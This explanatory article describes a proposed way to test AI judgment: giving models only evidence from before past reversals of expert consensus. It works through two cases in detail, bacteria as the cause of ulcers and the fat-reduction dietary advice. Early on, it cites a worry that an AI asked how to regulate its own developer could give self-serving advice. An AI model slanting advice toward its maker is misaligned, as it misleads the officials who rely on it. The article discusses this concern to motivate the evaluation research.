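# Testing AI judgment on past reversals of expert consensus, using knowledge cutoffs

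## What does it mean to test an AI on the past mistakes of experts?

Testing AI judgment on past reversals of expert consensus is a proposed way to find out how far to trust an AI system that disagrees with experts. The tester picks a question on which experts agreed and later changed their minds, gives the system only material published before the change, and asks how well the evidence supported the accepted view. The tester can mark the answer because the dispute has since been settled.

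Such a test is needed because the AI's reasoning is hard to check directly. Suppose a patient asks an AI system about a treatment guideline, and it answers that the guideline is wrong. Its argument may draw on more papers than any one person could read. Experts in the field are best placed to check the argument, but they hold the view it disputes, and a layperson can't judge who is right. The researcher Carl Shulman described a related worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI has reason to doubt it but no easy way to settle the doubt.

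People in this position often rely on a human adviser's track record. An AI could have one too, if somebody scored it on old disputes. That record could be one reason to trust the AI, but its weakness is that the AI may have read how the disputes ended.

### Models, cutoffs and backtests

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by using a huge body of writing, called its training data, to adjust billions of numerical settings until the predictions improve. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions usefully. The information in a model's answers comes mostly from its training data, plus any documents that a user or search tool supplies with the question.

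A model's training data is supposed to include only text written up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. In practice, some later text gets in. A book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1970, and a web page dated 2019 may contain a paragraph an editor added in 2021. Any information from after the cutoff that reaches the model, through its training data or otherwise, is called leakage.

The test is a backtest, a term from finance. An investor can backtest a rule for buying shares by running it on twenty years of old prices and counting what it would have earned. At each date, the rule can use only earlier prices. Backtests go wrong when later information affects the rule's choices. For example, if the investor's list of companies includes only those that still exist today, the rule never buys a firm that went bankrupt, so its earnings look higher than they would have been.

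For an AI, the same precaution means a knowledge cutoff before the reversal. One way to get this is to use a vintage model, a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. A cheaper way is to take a present-day model and try to stop it from using later knowledge, for instance by disguising the case. But a present-day model's training data include the outcomes of most historical disputes, so a correct answer may be only recall.

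### What counts as a consensus, and as a reversal

A consensus is the position that most qualified experts, or the bodies that speak for them, held at a given date. The experts and the bodies can disagree. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* describes the long American dispute over mammograms for women in their forties. In 1997, a conference convened by the National Institutes of Health concluded that the data did not support screening women under 50. Congress then voted 98–0 to have the National Cancer Institute support screening anyway, and the institute complied. A tester who wanted to use the 1997 consensus would have to specify which group's position counted.

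A consensus also tends to lag behind the evidence, partly by design. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative, because strict rules of evidence protect against bias and let people with different starting assumptions agree. Such rules also delay consensus. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Delays like this make the backtest worthwhile, because they give a careful reader a chance to get ahead of the field.

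A reversal occurs when better evidence leads experts to replace a consensus with a contrary or clearly different position. The National Cancer Institute's change of position in 1997 does not qualify, because it resulted from a vote rather than new data. Gradual change is harder to classify. S-matrix theory dominated particle physics in the 1950s and 1960s, but it always had sceptics, who kept developing the rival theory that eventually replaced it, and no single date marks the change. Scientific American argues that mature fields mostly change in this way and that total reversals are rare.

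A reversal also does not prove that the experts reasoned badly, because a position can fit all the evidence available at the time and still be false. A model that found nothing wrong with such a position would have made no error of judgment, but it would lose points under a crude scoring scheme.

Past reversals make very different test material. Sometimes a trial refutes a practice. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed sensible because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Cases like this are the clearest because they have a date and a measured result, and because a reader could have asked the right question beforehand, namely whether anyone had run the experiment.

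In other cases a new causal theory replaces an old one. Many people in nineteenth-century Germany thought tuberculosis was hereditary, until Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible in 1882. Another example is the discovery a century later that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. The later answer in such cases is usually beyond dispute, but often no one had made the decisive observation before the reversal. Someone reading about tuberculosis in 1880 could not have learned of Koch's bacterium, but could still have noticed that heredity was not the only available explanation, since a disease that runs in families might also be spreading between people who share a house.

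Experts have softened some guidelines or still argue about them, as with mammography. American medical organisations recommended in 1989 that screening begin at 40. Three years later a Canadian randomised trial, the first designed to test screening under 50, found that it did not reduce deaths. Radiologists and advocacy groups attacked how the researchers had run the trial, and the argument went on for decades. A model that had called the 1989 advice weakly supported would deserve some credit, but how much depends on who scores it, because experts dispute the answer key, meaning the later judgment against which a tester scores the model. A single score that combined guidelines like these with refuted practices and replaced theories would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

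### Noticing, replacing and predicting

Physicists used to take for granted that the mirror image of a physical process behaves just like the original, a principle called parity. In 1956 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee found that nobody had tested this principle for the weak nuclear force, which is responsible for radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team then did the experiment and found that parity does not hold for it. The result stunned Yang, according to Scientific American.

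Before the experiment, Yang and Lee noticed that a consensus was weakly supported. They could do this by reviewing others' work, without knowing how the experiment would turn out.

Recognizing that a consensus is wrong is a separate task from working out what is true, and usually an easier one. In the case of malaria, some scientists did the first but not the second. Doctors had blamed bad air since the ancient Greeks. When the French physician Alphonse Laveran saw living protozoa (single-celled organisms, but not bacteria) in patients' blood and named them as the cause, the fiercest opposition came from followers of Louis Pasteur. They had also given up bad air as a sufficient explanation, but were wrongly sure that the cause was a bacterium.

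Predicting that experts will change their minds is different again, because it means forecasting what people and institutions will do. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. Within days, a group of aerosol researchers and ventilation engineers contacted it with evidence to the contrary. The organisation conceded the point in stages and first used the word "airborne", for some settings, in December 2021. Someone who judged the evidence correctly in April 2020 could easily have been wrong by a year about when the organisation would concede. Someone who knows how committees work might also foresee a change of policy without understanding any of the science.

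People often combine these tasks in the question "would the AI have seen it coming?" The main subject here is noticing. A flag is a model's statement, made from pre-reversal evidence, that a consensus is probably wrong or weakly supported. Those two judgments differ, since an honest reader in 1956 could have called parity conservation untested for the weak force and still have bet on it. Flags are the fairest thing to ask for because they require only what a model can learn from reading. They are also the kind of claim a user meets today when an AI contradicts the experts. But flags are easy to produce, and a model that flags everything will catch every reversal. A test therefore has to include accepted views that held up, and count each flag on one of them as a false alarm. Success at invention or forecasting is only indirect evidence of how well a model notices weaknesses in a consensus.

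### Where the idea came from

The proposal took shape around 2024 among people working on "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people form accurate beliefs. Lukas Finnveden set out its core idea in January 2024 in *Project ideas* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Testers can control what an AI has seen far more easily than what a person has seen, so they can run systematic experiments on whether the AI infers the right answers to questions whose answers it has never seen. Finnveden argued that consistent success would indicate that the system reports honestly and investigates well. The experiments might also show which rules of thumb work best when the evidence is not overwhelming.

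Finnveden also gave a political reason for starting early. People with opposed views may be able to agree that an AI method is sound while nobody knows which side of today's controversies its results will support. Once the results are known, anyone who dislikes them has a motive to deny that the method is sound.

Finnveden thanks Shulman for many of the ideas in the list, without specifying which. Shulman's own version, public by August 2024 in the 80,000 Hours interview, is more of a procedure. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether one would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side. They would measure how much each rule improves an AI's answers to questions with known answers, and keep the set of rules small and simple so that nobody could hide the answers in it. Then they would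 try the rules on hard historical questions, such as whether an AI with all the data from 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. Rules that passed these tests could then be applied to questions for which decisive data do not exist.

Shulman also saw a problem in having only one history to test on, because its parts are connected. Once a tester corrects a model's answer about quantum mechanics, the model has a hint about nuclear weapons, so the next question is no longer a clean test.

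In August 2024 Finnveden returned to the subject in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* and called the method "past-casting". Finnveden suggests that someone would ideally train a competent model without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years, and use it to find out what kinds of reasoning do well over long periods.

The AI researcher Owain Evans introduced the name "vintage" in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk that treats 2024 as the present. It is unclear whether Evans or Finnveden had the idea first, and they may well have reached it separately. Evans explicitly compared the idea to financial backtesting. A model with a 2019 cutoff could try to forecast the next five years, including the course of the pandemic once early reports came in. One with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics, and one with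 a 1600 cutoff could try to discover Newton's laws and the theory of evolution. Evans conceded that some leakage was unavoidable, because later generations chose which old documents to keep, but thought it could be low enough for the results to be interesting.

The part of the talk most relevant to trust is about what Evans called gold standards, the examples of good judgment that developers need to train and test an AI. Evans listed three sources. Human raters can score the AI's answers, which is how developers train most chatbots. An algorithm can score them when the task has exact rules, such as determining who won a board game. Historical data can supply the rest, because it includes questions that were answered later.

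The first two sources fail for a dispute with experts. Raters who accept the consensus will tend to mark a correct objection as an error, and no algorithm computes whether a medical guideline is right. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* makes the general point that it is hard to make an AI's judgment excellent when nobody can assess its quality. History is the remaining source. The test for flags adapts the scientific examples in Evans's talk, which are about forecasting and invention. Evans did not propose scoring models on the errors of past experts.

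Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the idea. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported his "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis offered this as a criterion for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that by October he expected such a system within two to three years. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford cited both Evans's phrase and Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie* (2026), when they released a vintage model of their own.

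Hassabis's question is perhaps the most demanding test of whether a model can replace a mistaken view with a true one. Flagging Newton's theory of gravity as doubtful would be much easier. By 1911 astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly in a way that the theory does not explain. Special relativity, then six years old, ruled out any influence that travels faster than light, while Newton's gravity acts across any distance at once. A model that called Newtonian gravity doubtful based on those two facts would be right, even though it would fail the Einstein Test.

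## Could a reader before 1982 have seen that bacteria cause ulcers?

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They affect up to one person in ten. In 1980 most specialists blamed excess stomach acid. Doctors now attribute most ulcers to a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and cure them with antibiotics, though aspirin and similar drugs also cause some. The evidence for this accumulated over several decades, so a tester can choose different cutoffs and ask what the papers published by then supported. Before 1982 a careful reader could have seen that the argument against a bacterial cause was weak, but could not have known that bacteria were the cause.

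### About 1960: worth pursuing

The acid theory had good evidence. Its slogan, "no acid, no ulcer", dates from 1910. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid could produce ulcers by itself, and in the 1940s he began treating patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which triggers acid secretion. The operation seemed to work. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers spread among troops in the Second World War. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) recounts that by about 1950 many researchers thought several causes worked together. One theory from 1950 weighed the sum of a patient's risk factors against the patient's resistance, and did not list bacteria among the factors. A tester who recorded the 1960 consensus as "acid causes ulcers" would be simplifying it.

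The bacterial theory had a poor record by comparison. Microscopists had seen bacteria in ulcers since 1875, but nobody could say which kind mattered. In the 1900s a researcher named Turck suspected *Bacillus coli*, and in 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Others failed to reproduce either result, and Rosenow's remedy, cutting out the infected parts, was dangerous and impractical. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but their study was small and they saw no evidence in it that the bacteria caused disease.

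In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a much larger study. Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints, and reported no bacteria. The usual explanation for this misleading result is that Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but spiral bacteria badly. Warren and Marshall, the Australians who identified the bacterium three decades later, used a silver stain, as Šešelja and Straßer point out in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*. In 1954 researchers already routinely used silver to find the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis. Freedberg and Barron had stressed its importance for the stomach in a paper that Palmer cited, so a reader in 1955 could have found the flaw by following up that reference.

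Philosophers disagree about whether researchers should have kept looking. Kevin Zollman wrote that after Palmer's study "everything was 'done by the book'" and that one could hardly criticise scientists for dropping the bacterial hypothesis. Šešelja and Straßer think the hypothesis was still worth pursuing. By their standard, a hypothesis doesn't have to be probably true, but its supporters need reasonable replies to the evidence against it and research left to do. Supporters of the bacterial hypothesis could answer Palmer by pointing to the silver stain, and could answer the objection that acid kills bacteria by pointing out that some kinds tolerate acid better than others. They could also have tried antibiotics. In the late 1950s Lieber and Lefèvre published studies of how an antibiotic affected the ammonia in gastric juice, and this line of work eventually showed that bacteria produced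 the enzyme responsible for the ammonia.

The two standards can differ widely. Someone who thought in 1960 that there was a one-in-ten chance that bacteria caused ulcers should still have wanted a colleague to repeat Palmer's study with a silver stain, because the work would have been cheap and ulcers were common. But that person should not have told a patient that bacteria had probably caused the patient's ulcer.

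Palmer may also have mattered less than people in this debate assumed. Radomski and colleagues searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in a list with other causes, while "acid" or a related word appeared in 145. The search covered a single database and may have missed some papers, but the disparity is so large that researchers had very likely lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published. This is a problem for a test, because a model trained on that literature would seldom have encountered the bacterial hypothesis and might have overlooked it as the doctors did.

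### About 1980: a better-founded suspicion

By 1980 the acid theory looked stronger. Drugs such as cimetidine could now suppress acid secretion, and treatments that suppressed or neutralised acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on a placebo, according to Kimball Atwood, a doctor who writes for the blog Science-Based Medicine. This made it natural to infer that acid was the cause, although the ulcers typically came back when patients stopped treatment, and nobody knew why some people produced too much acid.

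Researchers had also found bacteria again. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones reported them in about 80% of their gastric ulcer specimens. They also found that the drug carbenoxolone healed ulcers but left the surrounding inflammation just as severe, which suggests that something besides the ulcer was still wrong. When they tried to grow the bacteria, they got only *Pseudomonas*, an unrelated kind, and misidentified what they had seen. In 1979 Fung, Papadimitriou and Matz described similar bacteria.

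A few doctors had treated ulcers with antibiotics, though a reader would have struggled to learn of it. In 1958, John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began giving patients a mixture of three antibiotics and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results, but his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would take his mixture and 50 would have conventional treatment, but the authorities refused. A medical disciplinary committee later fined him.

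Atwood thinks the authorities treated Lykoudis unfairly, but adds that at the time nobody could easily have told him from a quack. He relied on testimonials, and he never saw, grew or identified the bacteria he was supposedly killing. An AI that believed him in 1970 on that evidence would have reached the right answer by a bad rule, and the sensible response was to run a trial of his treatment.

At the end of 1980, a careful reader could have called the belief in a sterile stomach doubtful and the bacterial hypothesis well worth a proper study, but not probable. Nobody had grown the organism or compared patients with and without it in a planned study of ulcers, and the bacteria might simply have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had been seeing the bacteria since 1979 but had not published his observations, so a test with this cutoff has to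 leave them out.

### About 1986: probable, but not established

Warren first saw the bacteria in a biopsy from a man with severe gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. According to a teaching case from NSTA, the American science teachers' association, he noticed a thin blue line on the surface of the tissue, turned up the magnification and thought he saw bacteria. A silver stain then made them much easier to see. The original slide was stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which Palmer had also used, so the stain alone may not explain why Palmer saw no bacteria.

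In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, Thagard (1997) describes what happened next. Barry Marshall, a trainee who joined Warren in 1981, designed a study of 100 patients. Only people with gastritis had the bacterium, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it. About thirty attempts to grow the bacterium failed because laboratory staff threw the plates away after two days. An attempt succeeded in April 1982, when a culture was left in the incubator for five days over the Easter weekend. Warren and Marshall announced the bacterium in *The Lancet* in 1983 and published the full study there in 1984. They wrote that the bacterium "may be an important factor in the aetiology of these diseases", and acknowledged that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

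Marshall then tried and failed to infect pigs, so he drank a culture himself after an endoscopy had shown that his stomach was healthy. Within about a week he was vomiting, and a biopsy found both gastritis and the bacteria. He published the result in 1985. It was good evidence that the bacterium causes gastritis, and counted against the idea that the bacterium only moves into damaged tissue. But his gastritis cleared up by itself and he never developed an ulcer, so the case that the bacterium causes ulcers still rested mainly on a correlation.

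Thagard argues that in 1983 a typical gastroenterologist had coherent reasons to reject the bacterial theory. The rival acid theory had produced effective drugs, and the bacterial theory contradicted the belief that nothing could live in the stomach for long. Contamination could explain the few times bacteria had been seen there. Thagard does not express this as a probability because he thinks any choice of numbers would be arbitrary.

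The objection that the stomach is sterile soon failed, because bacteriologists elsewhere could also see the organism and grow it. By 1986, a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that bacteria probably had a part in duodenal ulcers, or could just as reasonably have waited for a trial. The theory was not yet established, because no controlled trial had shown that getting rid of the bacterium stops ulcers from coming back.

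### The trials, and the story of a stubborn profession

Marshall and colleagues published such a trial in 1988. They took 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the bacterium, and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth, a metal whose compounds act against the bacterium. Each patient also took an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had the bacterium and in 61% of those who still did. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 21% of the patients without the bacterium and 84% of those with it.

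Those figures compare patients by whether they lost the bacterium, rather than by the treatment they were randomly assigned. Critics also noted that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, and that it darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking. Walter Peterson raised the problem of bismuth in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Two years later, an Austrian team reported a trial without bismuth, in which ulcers returned in 85% of the patients who took only the acid-suppressing drug ranitidine and 2% of those who also took two antibiotics.

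In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. The panel cited the marked fall in recurrence once the infection was gone as its strongest evidence, and noted that the data were thinner for gastric than for duodenal ulcers. Some doctors were still unconvinced. In 1995 John Graham objected in *The Lancet* that nobody had yet produced an ulcer by infecting a person or an animal.

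The popular story that a complacent profession ignored a young outsider for a decade has some basis. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 reports submitted for its 1983 meeting, including Marshall's. Peterson later told Good Morning America that Marshall called the sceptics the "Acid Mafia" and "came across as a zealot".

Atwood replies that discoveries need preparation. Doctors had no simple way to take stomach tissue from living patients until flexible endoscopes became common in the late 1970s, and bacteriologists were only then learning to grow bacteria that were this difficult to culture. During the same years the medical profession accepted infectious causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS, so it does not seem to have been generally closed to new ideas.

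The dates support Atwood's defence for the years after 1984. The official consensus came six years after the first large trial and about one year after the Austrian trial that dealt with bismuth. The defence is weaker for the earlier period. Palmer had collected tissue from 1,180 people by 1954, and silver stains were in ordinary use, yet hardly anyone used the stains on such tissue for the next twenty years. If an AI could have helped with ulcers, it would have been in that period, by suggesting an experiment.

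### The same answer at different dates

With a 1960 cutoff, the answer "bacteria probably cause most ulcers" would overstate the evidence and be right by luck. With a 1986 cutoff it would be bold but defensible, and by 1994 it would match official advice. The answer "Palmer's stain was unsuitable, so the question is open" would be better reasoned for a 1960 cutoff, but a tester who counted only outright rejections of the acid theory would mark it as a miss.

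Moore, Freeman and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this effect in *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model abstracts from successive years between 1975 and 2025 and had it score the support for two explanations of ulcers, from 0 (strongest support for psychological stress) to 100 (strongest support for bacterial infection). Scores were mostly below 50 before 1984 and were 75 or higher from 1987 onwards. Moore and colleagues therefore concluded that their system identified the bacterial explanation seven years before the 1994 consensus. With a 1980 cutoff, however, it would have favored the stress explanation.

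The result is weaker evidence of foresight than those seven years suggest. The test compared bacteria with stress, a weaker rival explanation than acid, which most specialists favoured in the 1980s. By 1987 *The Lancet* study had been out for three years, so the system was taking a side in a public dispute, not spotting something the field had overlooked. The o3 model is also a present-day model, and its training data included the outcome. Its low early scores suggest that it was at least following the abstracts, but the best clue available in 1960 was about a stain, a detail that abstracts rarely discuss.

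### What a test on ulcers would need

For a cutoff at the end of 1980, the tester would need full texts, including:

- Dragstedt's papers on acid and the vagus nerve, and the cimetidine trials with their relapse rates;
- reviews from the 1950s onwards that weigh acid, stress and other causes;
- Rosenow's papers on streptococci, and the reports that others could not repeat the work;
- Freedberg and Barron's 1940 paper and Palmer's 1954 paper;
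- Lieber and Lefèvre's studies of ammonia in the stomach;
- the sightings by Steer and Colin-Jones in 1975 and by Fung and colleagues in 1979.

Most of the pile should be about acid, surgery and stress, as most of the literature was. If half of it were about bacteria, the selection would hint at the answer. For a 1986 cutoff, the tester would add the Australian papers of 1983 to 1985 and a double-blind trial of the antibacterial drug furazolidone that *The Lancet* published in 1985. The trial is easy to miss because it isn't part of the usual story, but it is listed in a bibliography in the Hungarian medical history journal *Orvostörténeti Közlemények 188-189* (2004).

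The question put to the model should not mention bacteria. It might read: "What do specialists believe causes peptic ulcers? For each part of that view, say how strong the evidence is, which published finding fits it worst, and what study would test it best. Then give the probability that the view is substantially wrong." The proposed study shows whether the model has found something worth pursuing, and the probability separately shows how likely it thinks the experts are to be wrong.

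Adding this sentence would spoil the test: "Palmer, who did not use a silver stain, found no bacteria in the stomach." A reader could have checked it in 1954, but only someone who knew the outcome would have thought to mention the stain.

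## Was the advice to eat less fat an error, and was that visible at the time?

Nearly every specialist now accepts that bacteria cause most ulcers, so a tester can mark a model's answer. Dietary fat is a harder case, because experts still dispute the right answer. In 1977 and 1983, committees in the United States and Britain urged whole populations to eat less fat, especially saturated fat, to prevent heart disease. No trial had clearly shown that this would save lives, and a careful reader could have known that because experts told the American committee. It is much less clear that the advice was wrong. The US government has since dropped its limit on total fat, but both countries still advise people to limit saturated fat.

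### What the committees advised

Butter, lard and the fat on meat are rich in saturated fat, while corn oil and soybean oil are rich in polyunsaturated fat. *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), written by the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, recommended that Americans cut total fat from about 40% to about 30% of their calories, and saturated fat to about 10%. It also recommended that they eat no more than about 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, a little more than one egg contains.

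A British discussion paper proposed similar limits in 1983, which Robbins (1983) lists in *Agriculture and diseases of the circulatory system* as 30% of calories for total fat and no more than 10% for saturated fat. A minister told Parliament that the paper "is not a Government report" (Hansard, 1984), though some later accounts call it government advice. Official British advice on saturated fat rests on a different committee's 1984 report, according to Food Manufacture's *Where's the evidence for reducing sat fats?* (2013).

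Advice to limit total fat is separate from advice to limit saturated fat. Replacing butter with corn oil reduces saturated fat but not total fat, while replacing it with bread or sugar reduces both. An experiment on one of these changes provides little evidence about the other.

### What a reader could have known in 1977

The argument for the advice was that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol and that people with higher blood cholesterol have more heart attacks, so eating less saturated fat should prevent heart attacks.

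Feeding experiments had firmly established the effect on blood cholesterol. The physiologist Ancel Keys had even reduced it to a formula, which Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, give as

change in cholesterol = 1.3 × (2ΔS − ΔP)

Here ΔS and ΔP are the changes in the percentage of calories from saturated and polyunsaturated fat, and the result is in milligrams per decilitre of blood. Americans in 1976 got about 16% of their calories from saturated fat and 7% from polyunsaturated fat. The committee wanted 10% from each. The formula gives 1.3 × (−12 − 3), a fall of about 20, which is a tenth for someone who starts at 200.

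The evidence linking blood cholesterol to heart disease came mainly from cohort studies, which follow a group of people and record who falls ill. The best known, in Framingham, Massachusetts, found that high blood cholesterol was the strongest and most consistent risk factor.

The evidence linking diet directly to heart disease was weaker. Keys's Seven Countries Study followed 12,763 men and found more heart disease where people ate more saturated fat. But countries differ in many other ways, and according to the critical history in *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, the researchers recorded the diets of fewer than 5% of the men. In Finland, researchers gave one mental hospital a diet low in saturated fat for six years while another kept its normal food, and then swapped the diets. Patients had 14.4 cases of heart disease per 1,000 man-years on the experimental diet and 33.0 on the normal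 one. With only two hospitals, anything else that differed between them or changed over the years could have contributed to this large difference.

The committee heard about this weakness. Robert Levy, director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, testified in February 1977 that the benefit of lowering cholesterol was "still presumptive", and that no trial had shown a difference in heart attacks or deaths. He thought the trials had been inadequate, and he still favoured prevention. Edward Ahrens of Rockefeller University called advice to the public "premature, hence unwise". The second edition of *Dietary Goals* printed both statements, along with a foreword in which three senators asked for a warning in bold type that the value of dietary change "remains controversial".

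Most experts nevertheless supported the advice. In a survey of more than 200 scientists from 23 countries, about 92% thought that enough was known to recommend a moderate change of diet. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the committee, conceded that critics would say the committee had not proved its point. He argued that the right question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" His reasoning was that the change would probably help and could hardly hurt. A model could have supported the advice on that basis and still flagged the evidence as weak.

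The limit on cholesterol in food was the easiest part of the advice to doubt. In October 1977 Canada's health department reversed its earlier position and concluded that most people did not need such a limit. A British government committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1974.

### What the published trials showed

A randomised trial can test whether a diet prevents deaths, because random assignment tends to make the groups alike in everything except what they eat. *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines* (Harcombe, Baker and colleagues, 2015) pooled the six suitable trials published before 1983. The trials included 2,467 men, most of whom already had heart disease, and no women. The same number of men, 370, died in the groups that changed their diet as in the control groups. Heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups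 and 216 in the control groups, although cholesterol fell about twice as far in the diet groups.

For deaths from heart disease, the pooled risk ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.25. The data therefore did not show a benefit from the diet, but they are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer such deaths to a quarter more.

The trials also did not test the advice as the committees gave it. Five of the six studied neither a 30% limit on total fat nor a 10% limit on saturated fat. The sixth, in Sydney, aimed for 10% saturated fat, and 39 of the 221 men on its diet died, compared with 28 of 237 controls. Another of the six was the only one to test a diet low in total fat, and its investigators concluded in 1965 that such a diet "has no place in the treatment of myocardial infarction" (heart attack).

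The Sydney results appeared in 1978, the year after *Dietary Goals*. The other five trials had 172 deaths from heart disease in the diet groups and 191 in the control groups, a difference that slightly favours the diet but could easily be due to chance. Giving a model with a 1977 cutoff the pooled result of all six trials would leak later evidence.

A critic quoted in FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'* objected that the relevant question now is whether all the evidence up to 2015 supports the advice. That is the right question for someone deciding what to eat. A backtest also has to assess whether the evidence available in 1977 was strong enough to justify the advice, and keep that judgment separate from whether the advice was wrong, which depends on everything learned since.

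### The trial that stayed in a basement of the literature

The largest trial of the period was missing from the published record. From 1968 to 1973, Ivan Frantz and Keys ran the Minnesota Coronary Experiment in a nursing home and six state mental hospitals. They randomly assigned 9,570 patients to a diet rich in saturated fat or to one in which corn oil replaced about half of that fat. The trial had nearly four times as many people as the six published trials combined. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was on which diet.

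The investigators presented some material at conferences in 1975. Steven Broste, a student, analysed the deaths in a master's thesis in 1981. Frantz did not publish the main results until 1989, when he reported no significant benefit. Ramsden and colleagues later recovered the thesis, computer tapes and boxes of paper records. Among the 2,355 patients who stayed on the diets for at least a year, cholesterol fell by 13.8% with corn oil and by 1.0% without it. But the corn oil diet did not reduce deaths in the trial as a whole.

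Patients whose cholesterol fell furthest were more likely to die, with each drop of 30 milligrams per decilitre associated with a 22% higher risk of death. This correlation may not be causal, because illness can itself lower cholesterol, though it remained after adjustment for changes in weight and blood pressure. Ramsden and colleagues then pooled the Minnesota trial with four similar ones. The hazard ratio for deaths from heart disease was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.54, so the pooled trials also showed no clear benefit but did not rule one out.

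The trial has serious faults. Beinortas, Mahtani and Nunan calculate in *Revisiting the diet-heart hypothesis* that it lost more than 83% of its participants to follow-up, and they find that accounts of it give different totals for patients and deaths. Patients on the corn oil diet got 13% of their calories from linoleic acid, its main polyunsaturated fat, more than American medical advice recommends. Both groups got nearly 40% of their calories from fat, so the trial did not test eating less fat. It is reasonable evidence that large amounts of corn oil do not quickly save lives, but much weaker evidence about a moderate change of diet over decades.

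Nobody knows why publication took so long. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have wanted to work out whether the theory was wrong or only the trial had failed, and that journals might have rejected results so contrary to accepted belief. They also speculate that prompt publication might have changed the 1977 advice.

### The case that the advice on saturated fat was right

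The American Heart Association defended the advice in a 2017 advisory by Frank Sacks and colleagues. Sacks's group pooled four trials that replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat and found about 30% less cardiovascular disease, roughly the benefit of statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. They included the Finnish hospital trial but excluded the Minnesota trial, partly because most patients ate the diet too briefly, and the Sydney trial, because the men ate a margarine containing trans fat, an industrial fat now known to harm the heart.

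The answer largely depends on which trials are included. A 2017 meta-analysis, *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat*, found no likely benefit in adequately controlled trials and attributed earlier favourable results to inadequately controlled ones. Both sides have reasons for excluding certain trials, but they made those exclusions decades later, when the results of each trial were already known.

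Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, used a wider set of trials. In the 2020 edition of its review, Lee Hooper and colleagues found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about 17%, but had little or no effect on deaths. *Dietary fats* (Veerman, 2016) notes that an earlier edition combined trials that replaced saturated fat with different things, including carbohydrate and protein. The review therefore offers moderate support for the general advice and less for any particular replacement.

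British advisers reached a firmer conclusion in 2019. They considered 47 systematic reviews and meta-analyses and saw no need to change the limit of about 10%, according to the government's announcement, *Reducing saturated fat lowers blood cholesterol and risk of CVD*.

The advice on total fat has fared worse. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, randomly assigned 48,835 women to a low-fat diet or their usual food, and reported in 2006 that the diet had not significantly reduced heart disease after about eight years. In 2015, according to Veerman, the US guidelines stopped treating total fat and cholesterol in food as concerns. The reversal is incomplete, because the World Health Organization still recommends limiting fat to 30% of calories.

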